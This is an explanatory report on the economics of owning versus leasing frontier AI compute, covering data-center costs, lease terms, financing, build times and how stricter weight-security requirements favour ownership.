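# Building or leasing frontier AI compute: cost, speed and the effect of stricter security

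## What owning compute means and why a developer would want to

Frontier AI models, those that match or exceed the most capable of their day, need computing power for training and for serving. During training, a developer passes huge amounts of text, images and other data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make it up, until it performs well. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users. Both need specialized chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's custom TPUs, and the industry calls the capacity of those chips "compute". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute in 2025 for serving and the rest for research and training, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and buildings.

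Developers wire many thousands of these chips into clusters housed in data centers. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware, stand near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or an operator. Because sites hold different chips, analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. The leading sites in mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in Memphis, now the largest known site.

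People in the industry usually give the size of a data center as its electricity draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A site that draws 1 GW uses as much electricity as around a million American homes. They do not always say whether they mean IT power, which is what the servers and network equipment use, or facility power, which also includes cooling and losses and is typically about 1.3 times IT power. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power, so the whole site needs roughly 1,246 × 1.3 ≈ 1,620 MW. If a company announces a 1 GW campus and means facility power, the servers and network equipment get about 770 MW.

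OpenAI's power capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its compute grew faster, about 17-fold, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more work per watt. The IT power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer that owns its data centers therefore has to keep building larger ones.

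### Four layers, each with its own owner

A data center comes apart into four layers:

- land and building, including the cooling plant
- electricity supply, meaning a grid connection or a power plant and the contracts behind it
- chips, with the servers, networks and storage around them
- daily operation, meaning the staff and software that install, monitor, repair and guard the machines

One company can hold all four layers, but they often belong to different firms. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips under contract, owns and runs its chips. But it leases essentially all of its 49 data centers from third parties, according to measuredai's *Neoclouds*.

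Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has separated the layers further. In October 2026 it told prospective shareholders about a program called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that others operate for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that Anthropic now makes two separate decisions, committing to the building early and to the chips later. Its equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom run five years, while some power and facility agreements run 20. At some planned sites, on-site gas-fired plants will supply the electricity and Anthropic will pay for the fuel.

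It is harder to tell from outside who does the daily work at such a site. Anthropic has announced custom-built data centers in Texas and New York with a company named Fluidstack. According to Lockwood, a specialist in large computing systems, a third party develops the land and puts up the building, Fluidstack installs and operates the chips, and Anthropic runs its workloads on them. Google steps in if Fluidstack cannot meet its lease. Lockwood is unsure about Fluidstack's role, but Anthropic's prospectus supports the guess by naming Fluidstack as a provider of both development and operations services.

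Compute is self-owned when the AI developer that uses it controls the building, the chips and the daily operation. The definition excludes electricity because even a developer that owns everything else will often buy power from a utility. Compute is leased when another company owns or operates the capacity and the developer pays for it. The length of commitment varies widely. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX for capacity in two clusters lets either side cancel on ninety days' notice, while its lease of about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus lasts twenty years, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

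A dedicated site run by a contractor falls between hourly cloud rental and full ownership. Macquarie (2026), the asset manager, announced one such venture, Theseus Infrastructure, in August with Anthropic and the Singaporean investor GIC. Theseus will develop and operate purpose-built sites and lease them to Anthropic, while Macquarie's funds and GIC own the platform. Journalists have described these arrangements in nearly opposite terms. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, presents Anthropic Direct as essentially the company setting up its own data centers. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, stresses that Anthropic will not own, build or fund anything at the Theseus sites. For security, who operates a site matters more than who owns it, because a contractor's technician handles the chips every week, whereas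 a lender that holds title to them may never go near them. By that test a dedicated site is still leased compute, though a sole tenant can ask for much more than a cloud customer can.

### Who has to be trusted

The main thing to protect is the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, concentrates on them because they hold the whole result of a developer's spending on data, chips and research, and anyone who copies them avoids that spending. It cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) to run such a model once trained. A thief would also escape the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The size of the weights helps the defender. They fill terabytes, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes, so nobody can memorize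 them or pass them on in conversation. A thief has to carry the files out of the building or send them over a network, so it matters who can touch the machines.

Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the equipment, software and people that must behave properly for a system to stay secure. They try to keep it small. We can compare the trusted computing base of one hall of chips that holds a finished model, first when a landlord owns and runs the hall, then when the developer does.

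| Who or what could expose the weights | Leased site | Owned site |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's technicians, guards and administrators | Must be trusted | Gone |
| Landlord's management network and control software | Must be trusted | Gone; the developer runs its own |
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Must be trusted | Must be trusted |
| Suppliers of servers, cables, cooling and power equipment | Must be trusted | Must be trusted |
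| Builders and repair contractors | Must be trusted | Must be trusted, on terms the developer sets |
| Developer's own staff | Must be trusted | Must be trusted, and there are more of them |

Owning the building reduces the table's six entries to four. The management network has its own line because it is a separate set of connections that operators use to control the machines, and IAPS lists it among the routes an intruder could use to take weights out. The lower four lines are sobering because an attacker who tampers with a power unit or a cable before delivery gets the same foothold whoever owns the building.

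An owned site still needs people to replace failed chips, but they are on the developer's payroll, so the developer can choose, vet, monitor and dismiss them. That control is valuable because the experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Ownership also makes responsibility for security clearer. IAPS considers weaknesses among the most urgent to fix when several vendors share responsibility for defending against them. But owning the site closes only some of the routes to stealing model weights. RAND identified 38, in nine categories, and warned that strength against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

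Many companies that lease out compute also compete with the developers that rent it. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors about this risk with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and sell rival AI products. They might put their own needs first in a shortage, the company said, and could learn about its business from what it orders. These would be reasons for a developer to want independence even if it trusted its suppliers' staff not to steal from it.

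A developer that runs its own data center with an inexperienced team could end up less secure than one that leases. Large cloud companies have guarded data centers for years, and RAND advises organizations at the bottom of its scale to rely on established providers and products. Better chips might also let a developer lease without having to trust the landlord. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, so that an attacker who compromises the surrounding server cannot read them. They found that the products on sale fell short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and chip vendors left physical attacks out of the threats they designed against. Those attacks include tampering by a technician, so for now the chips cannot replace control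 over who enters the room.

Owning compute protects a model's weights more than the ideas behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with those ideas, the techniques and design knowledge used to build a model, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. People can carry what they learn this way out of an office as easily as out of a data center.

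### RAND's five security levels

How much all this matters depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 scheme defines five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attack a system should withstand:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional opportunists, the capable individuals and groups who put moderate effort into a target or do not pick one at all.
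- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Disgruntled employees and industrial spies belong here.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, of the kind that the top nations can run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Thiergart and colleagues picture the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

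The case for owning compute gets stronger at higher security levels. At SL1, RAND's measure for physically protecting weights is to use a cloud provider's data centers. By SL4, RAND expects that developers may have to change how data centers are set up, and at SL5 everyone who enters needs supervision. A developer that leases can't require such changes unless its contract allows it.

Nobody had reached SL5 when RAND published its study, and RAND judged the level impossible at the time. Nevo, the study's first-named author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposes that the US government, rather than developers, own such sites and run them in partnership with companies, as it does its national laboratories. Private ownership is thus one of several routes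 to strict security, and even a developer that owns its site might need the state's help to reach SL5.

### Who owns and who leases at the end of 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories mainly use their parent companies' compute, though Epoch AI notes that Meta has also signed deals to rent. Dina reports that Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will never own. Microsoft owns a vast amount of compute and rents capacity to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI was the only major independent AI developer to own most of the compute it used. SpaceX has since bought xAI and now also rents compute to others, including Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic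 from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, though the first Anthropic Direct site began operating this year.

Developers that lease can still obtain large amounts of compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 rank OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lease, first and third among five leading developers, with 1.74 million and 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Musk's company, which had built its own compute, came last with 615,000. The five differ in age, revenue and backers, so the ranking doesn't show how any of them would have done under the other arrangement. But it does show that leasing, the alternative for a developer considering ownership, has already supplied compute on the largest scale.

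The owner gives up that alternative but has one fewer outside company, with its staff and control systems, to trust. How much money, staff and time does this take, and how much more does it take when security must be strict?

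## The capital cost of building compared with the price of leasing

A developer that builds a data center pays for most of it before the site can train or serve models. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion. A tenant pays over time and often pays more. The difference depends on what it rents, for how long, and how soon it needs the machines.

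### What one gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a campus with 200 MW of facility power at $8.2 billion. About 167 MW of that power reaches the servers and network equipment, enough for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips at 142 kW per rack. The IT equipment costs $5.6 billion, about two-thirds of the total, and most of that is for the racks, at about $4 million each. The building costs $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. Five such campuses would have a gigawatt of facility power.

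Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to IT hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh's total of $41 billion is per gigawatt of facility power, which includes cooling and losses. Dividing Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion by the 167 MW that reaches the IT equipment gives $49 billion per gigawatt, about 12% above Epoch AI's estimate. The gap is wider on facility power, where Epoch AI's figure is about $30 billion. This is partly because Van Nieuwerburgh assumes cooling and losses add only 20% to the IT load, while Epoch AI typically finds about 30%. A site with lower overheads can fit more servers into each gigawatt it draws, which raises its cost per gigawatt.

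The choice of chip also affects the cost. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* covers a site in New York State that probably runs Google's TPU v7 chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 378 MW of IT power in early 2027 at a cost of $14.3 billion, or $38 billion per gigawatt. That is $11 billion per gigawatt less than Van Nieuwerburgh's campus of Nvidia chips on the same measure. A company's headline cost per gigawatt is therefore hard to interpret until the company says which kind of power it means and which chips it will install.

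### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

To compare a purchase with a rent, we can ask what equal yearly payment would pay off the purchase, with interest, over the life of the equipment. The annuity formula gives that payment:

A = rP / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here P is the purchase price, r the yearly interest rate, n the number of years and A the yearly payment. Chips and buildings need separate calculations because they have different lifespans. This example assumes that the IT equipment lasts five years, the building and power infrastructure last twenty, and the interest rate is 10% a year. The IT equipment accounts for two-thirds of the $41 billion, or $27.3 billion, which leaves $13.7 billion for the building and power infrastructure.

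- IT equipment: 0.10 × 27.3 / (1 − 1.10^−5) ≈ $7.2 billion a year
- Building and power: 0.10 × 13.7 / (1 − 1.10^−20) ≈ $1.6 billion a year

The total is about $8.8 billion a year before running costs. IT equipment makes up two-thirds of the purchase price but more than four-fifths of the yearly cost, because its cost must be recovered in a quarter of the time. Electricity would add only about $0.6 billion a year for a site that drew its full gigawatt all year, at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour.

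Each of these assumptions is open to dispute, so the table shows how the yearly capital cost of the same 1 GW campus, in billions of dollars, changes as they vary.

| Life of the IT equipment | 6% interest | 10% interest | 15% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 years | 7.7 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| 7 years | 6.1 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

The yearly cost depends most on how long the chips are worth running. If that is three years rather than five, the yearly cost at a 10% interest rate rises by $3.8 billion, while raising the rate from 10% to 15% adds $1.5 billion. An owner also pays for idle hours. At 70% utilization, the $8.8 billion yearly cost buys only 0.7 GW of useful work, so a full gigawatt of useful work costs 8.8 / 0.7 ≈ $12.6 billion a year, an increase of $3.8 billion, the same as from the shorter chip life.

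### What tenants pay

Landlords quote rents per megawatt or per chip, so the owner's capital cost of $8.8 billion a year has to be converted to those units. The campus has about 833 MW of IT power, so the cost is $10.6 million per megawatt a year, with $1.9 million for the building and power and about $8.6 million for IT equipment. At 72 GPUs (graphics processors) per GB300 rack, the campus has around 421,000 GPUs, and the capital cost is about $2.40 per GPU for each hour of the year.

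The cheapest option to lease is a powered shell, a building with electricity and cooling but no chips. Lockwood lists one such lease at River Bend in Louisiana, where the landlord, Hut 8, provides 245 MW for $7 billion over 15 years, or $1.9 million per megawatt a year. 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, gives a going rate of about $2 million. Both figures are almost exactly the annual cost of owning the building at 10% interest. On these numbers, a developer saves almost nothing by putting up its own building, so its reason for doing so must be control.

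When a lease includes the chips, its price is well above an owner's cost. 22V Research puts recent deals with two cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, at about $16 million per megawatt a year, compared with $10.6 million for an owner. This gap overstates the landlord's profit because the deals are for Vera Rubin, a newer generation of Nvidia chips, and a full compute lease normally includes operation and often electricity. Still, subtracting $2 million for the shell leaves $14 million for the chips and their operation, compared with about $8.6 million for an owner's IT equipment. Any savings from leasing less would come from this part of the lease.

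SpaceX's prices exceed an owner's cost by even more. In June 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across its two Colossus sites, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) by Cape Fear Advisors. A month has about 730 hours, so the price is 1.25 billion / (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). The same calculation gives $11.46 per GPU-hour.

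| Arrangement | Tenant pays | Owner's capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building lease at River Bend | $1.9 million per MW-year | $1.9 million |
| Full compute leases, Nscale and Lambda | about $16 million per MW-year | $10.6 million |
| Anthropic from SpaceX, June terms | $5.27 per GPU-hour | $2.40 |
| Google from SpaceX | $11.46 per GPU-hour | $2.40 |

Google owns more compute than almost anyone, yet it agreed to pay SpaceX nearly five times an owner's capital cost, partly because the machines were nearly ready. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose title is in Singapore dollars, reports that Google could cancel if SpaceX failed to deliver access to the chips by September 30, subject to a month's grace. A developer that starts building will wait at least a year for capacity and may have to turn customers away in the meantime. In the third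 quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. A company in that position can pay well above the normal price for extra chips and still do better than one that has none to sell.

The tenant also pays for the option to leave early. SpaceX describes its cloud contracts as typically lasting three years, with either party free to end them on 90 days' notice, so a landlord has good reason to want its money back quickly. A landlord with Van Nieuwerburgh's costs has spent about $97,000 per GPU on the campus. It recovers that in just under a year at Google's rate of some $8,400 per GPU a month, and in just over two years at Anthropic's June rate. A developer would need the capacity for roughly that long at each rate before owning costs less than leasing, even if the chips are worth nothing afterwards.

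These explanations do not account for the whole difference between the two customers. SpaceX gave the number of GPUs for each but not the models, and Anthropic's contract includes the older of the two Colossus sites. If Google is getting newer chips, each one does more work. Anthropic's terms have since changed, and it expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. That is 2.48 times the June rate, but we cannot work out an hourly price per chip without a matching chip count.

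### Anthropic's leases and Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer choosing to lease on a huge scale, because it had to disclose its obligations before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, enough to build about 12 MW at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. By June 30 it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub.

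Anthropic's obligations kept growing as the share sale approached. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's amended filing of November 10 listed $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, most of it for compute and supporting infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half the total is due before the end of 2030. Press reports from October give lower totals, partly because they omit later agreements and partly because they count different kinds of commitment.

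Anthropic now has enough money to build some of its own compute, though it may once have leased because it couldn't afford to build. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by late October the company had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. On November 18 Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share, and it was selling about 956 million shares itself, worth some $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together these sums would pay for about five 1 GW campuses, but not for the bills already coming due as well, so money remains a constraint.

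Anthropic says in the filing that it has persistently had more demand than compute and has underestimated its needs in the past, so it commits to buildings early and to chips later. This makes sense given how the cost of a campus divides. The building and power have to come first and make up a third of the cost, while the chips make up the rest and lose value quickly. On a 1 GW campus, Anthropic can commit $13.7 billion to the building and power now and decide how to spend the $27.3 billion for chips when it knows more about demand and about which chips are best.

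Anthropic does this through Anthropic Direct, its program of leased chips in dedicated sites. Outside partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic pays rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, according to Forlini. Anthropic has taken over part of the cloud company's role as the middleman who combines building, chips and operation into one price. The middleman's margin appears to come mainly from the chips, so the program could save a great deal, and Anthropic says it expects long-term economic advantages. 22V Research interprets the strategy the same way and notes that OpenAI is pursuing a similar one.

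Anthropic also wants to replace the expensive short-term compute that it buys when demand exceeds its plans. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5.0 billion of such compute, about half of its $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that this cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program.

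### Who puts up the money

Someone still has to raise $41 billion for each gigawatt that a developer leases. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes the sites that Fluidstack runs for Anthropic, where separate groups of lenders pay for the buildings and the chips. Five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. They lease the buildings to Fluidstack and repay the loans from its rent, which Google backs on certain conditions. The loans come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, around two-thirds of what Van Nieuwerburgh would expect the buildings and power to cost. Other investors or the companies themselves have to supply the rest.

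The chips are financed separately. A company set up solely for this purpose borrowed about $35 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which sells the systems, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, according to capefearadvisors.

Joint ventures split the capital cost among their owners. Macquarie and GIC will put up most of the equity for each project in Theseus, their venture with Anthropic. Equity investors are paid after lenders, so they take the first losses if a project fails. In return, they keep the site's remaining value when the lease ends.

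These structures can make leasing cheaper than owning, even after the landlords take a profit. Suppose a guarantee from Google lets a landlord borrow at 6%, while a young developer would have to pay 15% on its own credit. In the earlier table, the same gigawatt costs $7.7 billion a year for the landlord and $10.3 billion for the developer. The landlord could charge a third more than its costs, and the developer would still pay no more than it would as an owner. A developer with a strong balance sheet gains much less from leasing this way, which is one reason the case for owning improves as a company grows.

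The largest technology companies now use outside money too. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, exceed the cash from their operations. Van Nieuwerburgh worries that moving assets into separate vehicles makes the risk harder to see without removing it. A technology company can report little debt while the vehicle that owns its data center has a great deal, and many such vehicles depend on the same few tenants.

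Anthropic's suppliers are also a source of capital. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions on revenue and on certain compute agreements. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity under its contracts with Amazon. The financing helps Anthropic pay its bills, but it also gives the suppliers influence over where Anthropic gets additional compute.

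### How each choice goes wrong

An owner's main risk is being left with a campus full of chips that it cannot use or that newer chips have outperformed. Obsolescence is easy to underrate because old chips keep working. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet did around three-quarters more work per watt than two years earlier. An owner with a fixed electricity supply misses out on that improvement until it replaces its old chips. If it replaces them after three years, it may still owe two more years of payments.

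Idle capacity costs an owner less if it can lease the chips to someone else. SpaceX leases out chips beyond its own needs, and one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion. But an owner can count on this income only during a shortage. If demand for AI fell, the owner would need fewer chips for its own products just as other owners were also trying to lease out theirs.

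Under a take-or-pay lease, the tenant owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity, so leasing doesn't remove the risk of paying for unused capacity. Anthropic has to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Zinner found that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, though it can drop parts of the Microsoft contract if that capacity never arrives.

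Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company has tried to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is small compared with its compute bills. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the tenth percentile, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. This is sensible, but it helps explain why Anthropic keeps running short of compute and buying more at the highest prices.

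A long take-or-pay lease therefore gives a developer much of an owner's financial risk but not an owner's control over who enters the building. A five-year chip lease covers the whole life we assumed for the chips, so the landlord keeps little risk of obsolescence unless the tenant fails. For a developer that cares about security, this weakens the financial argument for leasing. If the developer will be bound to a site for many years anyway, owning it adds less commitment than the purchase price suggests.

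Only short contracts make it easy for a tenant to end the lease early, and they make it easy for the landlord too. When SpaceX and Anthropic first agreed terms, Elon Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period. SpaceX can give notice on one of the two agreements from January 2027 and on the other from March. It told US regulators in June that if the agreements ended, it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, which compete with Anthropic's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, but they have made multi-year commitments.

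SpaceX could withdraw the first of its capacity by early April, and the long-term capacity meant to replace it may not be ready by then. *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) by Cape Fear Advisors reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either can be ended by a party or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, a building or a permit. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. One agreement worth $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Musk claimed in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. As a rival supplier, he has an interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, some of this capacity will come late or not at all.

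## How long construction takes and what a delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a 100 MW AI data center in the United States takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, and another year to reach full capacity. Finding a site and getting permits takes additional time. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center capacity, reports that the process from buying land to delivery takes more than four years in some cases. A developer that leases a site still under construction waits through much of the same schedule.

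### The order of work

The work starts with land, a source of electricity and permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project high-risk until it has at least two of these, and preferably all three. The permits cover construction and, if the site will have its own gas plant, air pollution. One operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting generally happens at several sites at once, and that specialist firms often get the permits and then sell the sites to technology companies. A developer with enough money can therefore skip much of this stage by buying one of these sites.

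A data center needs transformers and switchgear to lower the voltage of the incoming electricity and distribute it. Most critical electrical equipment takes over a year to arrive, so experienced companies order it while still planning the site. Manufacturers ask for money up front to hold a place in the queue, which shuts out buyers with less capital. An OpenAI manager told The Information, a technology news site, that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

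Once construction starts, crews clear the land, pour foundations and put up a frame and roof. They then install the power and cooling equipment, bring in racks of chips, connect the network and test everything together.

Many of these steps can overlap. On a campus with several buildings, one crew can fit out the first while another raises the frame of the next, and factories can assemble power and cooling modules during the groundwork. In 2025, Meta put chips in industrial tents before the concrete walls of the permanent buildings had cured. SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, reports in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) that one tent site went from land clearing to first structures in eight weeks and came online faster than any other project in the review. But it also found that Meta's eleven projects took longer on average than the industry's.

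Testing comes last, and in a building that looks finished, power and cooling most often delay it. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus for Nebius, a cloud company, in four months. Late deliveries from suppliers pushed that to six. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw in satellite images that the shell went up remarkably fast, but in mid-December crews were still installing the chillers for the second 25 MW. They estimate that the 50 MW took ten or eleven months. DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of the year and had about 25 MW running. The construction was still very fast by industry standards, and this was DataOne's first data center in the United States.

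### Measured build times

Epoch AI dates three milestones for each large campus. Construction starts when satellite images or permits show crews clearing land or building. The site first operates when documents indicate a live electrical load, or when images show a finished building with power and cooling. The third milestone is when the whole site can draw 1 GW. Satellite images don't show the fitting out, so Epoch AI assumes it ends 150 days after the roof is completed, or later if the power or cooling equipment has not appeared. Up to five months of a measured build time may therefore be an assumption. For a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI instead adds six months to the completion dates in state filings.

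In November 2025, Epoch AI put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW at between 1 and 3.6 years for the campuses it was tracking. Some of those dates were still forecasts, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The first Colossus took 122 days by xAI's account, quoted in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but it occupies a former factory. Epoch AI also expected Meta's Prometheus site to pass 1 GW of facility power in May 2026. Its recent ranking of the largest sites lists Prometheus at 676 MW of IT power, or about 880 MW for the whole facility at the usual ratio. Part of the shortfall is because Epoch AI has stopped counting some of Meta's buildings there, according to its *Changelog*.

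Phillips-Robins and colleagues began with Epoch AI's data on 20 American projects, some of them unfinished. Projects with their own power plants averaged 13 months from start to first phase, and projects that relied on the grid averaged 25. The team raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because grid queues have lengthened and partly because Epoch AI may tend to track unusually fast projects. The headline estimate of 24 months is the average of the two adjusted figures, so a typical developer should expect a wait well above or below it, depending on where its electricity comes from. The same method gives 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, before any delay from the war with Iran, and 42 for Germany.

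SynMax's review covers 138 projects due to open in 2025, which account for 9 GW, or 82% of the capacity that the United States added that year. The median build was five months shorter than SynMax's older baseline, and large campuses were built as quickly as small ones. SynMax credits standardized designs, temporary structures such as tents, and closer control of suppliers. It did not publish the median itself, and its calculation excluded tents and the most extreme delays. The review also provides little information about projects that never break ground. Developers had claimed that nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 GW, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax expected around 200 to open, totaling about 10 GW.

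Builders can miss their deadlines even when they work faster than they used to. The Financial Times, using data from SynMax, reported that major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would finish more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

Estimates of how common delays are depend on which projects are counted. In February 2026 the data company Sightline Climate warned that as many as half of the world's projects due that year could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline had found up to 11 GW of announced capacity with no sign of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of this capacity was never likely to open in 2026. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of the year changed by about 1% for sites that the largest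 cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for sites that others build for tenants. They sell a competing forecast, but SynMax's count supports their main point that many announcements were never serious projects. A developer choosing a landlord will learn more from the landlord's equipment orders and past deliveries than from its announced opening date.

### When a site counts as operational

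Part of a campus can operate for more than a year before the whole campus is finished. In September 2024, Crusoe started building the first two of eight buildings for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with thousands of people working around the clock. Twelve months later, Crusoe announced that both were operational, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The two buildings can draw only about 0.3 GW of the 1.2 GW planned for the site.

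Even specialists had trouble tracking the rest of the construction. In April 2026, Epoch AI believed that 0.6 GW was running, until a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied half as much. Epoch AI then moved its estimated date for the last two buildings from July to November. By November 1, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the site at 824 MW of IT power and just over a million H100-equivalents, about what Epoch AI had projected for all eight buildings. The first phase took a year and the whole campus about 26 months.

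Companies also announce milestones that come well before operation. The Information pointed out that when Crusoe said it had "topped off" the eighth building at Abilene, it had only put up the frame. Vantage, the developer of the Shackelford County campus, has promised the first building there for late 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that this is when Vantage hands the building to its tenant, before full operation. Some companies call a site operational when it draws power and others when its chips are online. A tenant that wants an enforceable date should tie it to a number of working chips.

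### What a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW data center to find out what most affects its value. The model includes twelve years of costs and revenue, plus an estimate of the site's value at the end of that period. An American site has a life-cycle value of about $10 billion, discounted to the present. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

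| Change | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| 1-year delay | $543 million |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

A one-year delay costs more than doubling the electricity price, but a six-month delay costs less. Doubling the price has a modest effect because electricity costs less than 5% of the site's revenue in the model.

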